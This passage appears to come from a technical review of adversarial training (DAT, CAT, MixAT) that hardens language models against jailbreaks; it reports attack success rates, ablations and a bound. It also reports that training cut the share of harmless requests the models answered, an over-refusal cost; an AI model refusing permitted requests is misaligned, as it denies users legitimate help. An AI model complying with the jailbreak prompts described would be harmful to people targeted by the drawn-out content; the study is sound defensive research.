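| CAT on the usual prompts | 88 | 4 | 0 | 88 | 46.4 |
| MixAT | 77 | 4 | 2 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion-written prompts, no CAT | 23 | 20 | 88 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 32 | 8 | 0 | 36 | 46.4 |

Covering more prompts protects against different attacks than covering more perturbations does. CAT alone stops nearly all the random alterations but few of the diffusion-written prompts. Training on diffusion-written prompts alone has the opposite effect. DAT combines the two and cuts the success rate of the combined attacks to 36 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for the best earlier result. On Qwen2.5 14B, another open model, it cuts the rate from 75 to 18 per cent.

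Almost all of this gain is in one column, for prompts that a diffusion model wrote using the same procedure that produced DAT's training data. The test behaviours come from a different benchmark, so the model had to generalise to new requests, but not to a new way of wording them. In the terms used for images, DAT, unlike CAT and MixAT, has trained on this attack type. On the gradient-guided search, DAT does slightly worse than CAT, though a difference of four behaviours in 100 could be chance.

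Hu and colleagues report no test on past-tense or translated requests, although such requests motivate the paper. They show that diffusion-generated prompts succeed against other models far more often than gradient-optimised ones, and are more varied. Both findings make it plausible that the training prompts represent natural language well, but a direct test on translated requests would be stronger evidence.

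#### Does variety help, or just more data?

Two ablations address this. Raising the number of diffusion-written prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 lowered the success rate of new diffusion-written prompts from 54 to 22 per cent. But 16 prompts chosen from the least effective of the 1,000 gave a success rate of 61 per cent, worse than a single effective one. As with random feature statistics in images, variety helped only when the samples were harmful to begin with. (The 22 per cent is lower than the 32 in the table, perhaps because the models in this ablation answered fewer harmless requests, about 40 per cent.)

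A theorem supports the idea in principle. If the worst-case loss stays between $-M$ and $M$, and the diffusion model's prompts differ from natural ones by an average total variation distance of $\varepsilon$, then the losses on the two differ by at most $2M\varepsilon$. Total variation runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never overlap. With $M = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two losses differ by at most 1. But for whole prompts $\varepsilon$ could easily be close to 1, where the bound is close to $2M$, the largest difference possible anyway. Training also departs from the theorem, since it uses the 16 most effective prompts instead of typical ones and a fixed list of behaviours instead of the full range.

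In image classification, the method most like DAT is training with synthetic images, which also adds new inputs without changing the attack around each one. Synthetic data raised robust accuracy more than UAD-AT did, which fits the view that having too few training inputs is a larger problem than having too few perturbations per input. The analogy is imperfect because a synthetic image must match its label, whereas DAT needs only a prompt that might draw out a harmful answer.

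Training also reduced performance on harmless requests, the counterpart of clean accuracy. Llama 3 answered 66 per cent of harmless but alarming-looking requests before training and 46 per cent after either CAT or DAT, so DAT's wider range of prompts caused no further loss. Qwen2.5's figure fell from 75 per cent to 54 with CAT and 46 with DAT. Scores on a broad knowledge test hardly changed for Llama 3 and fell by 1.6 points for Qwen2.5.
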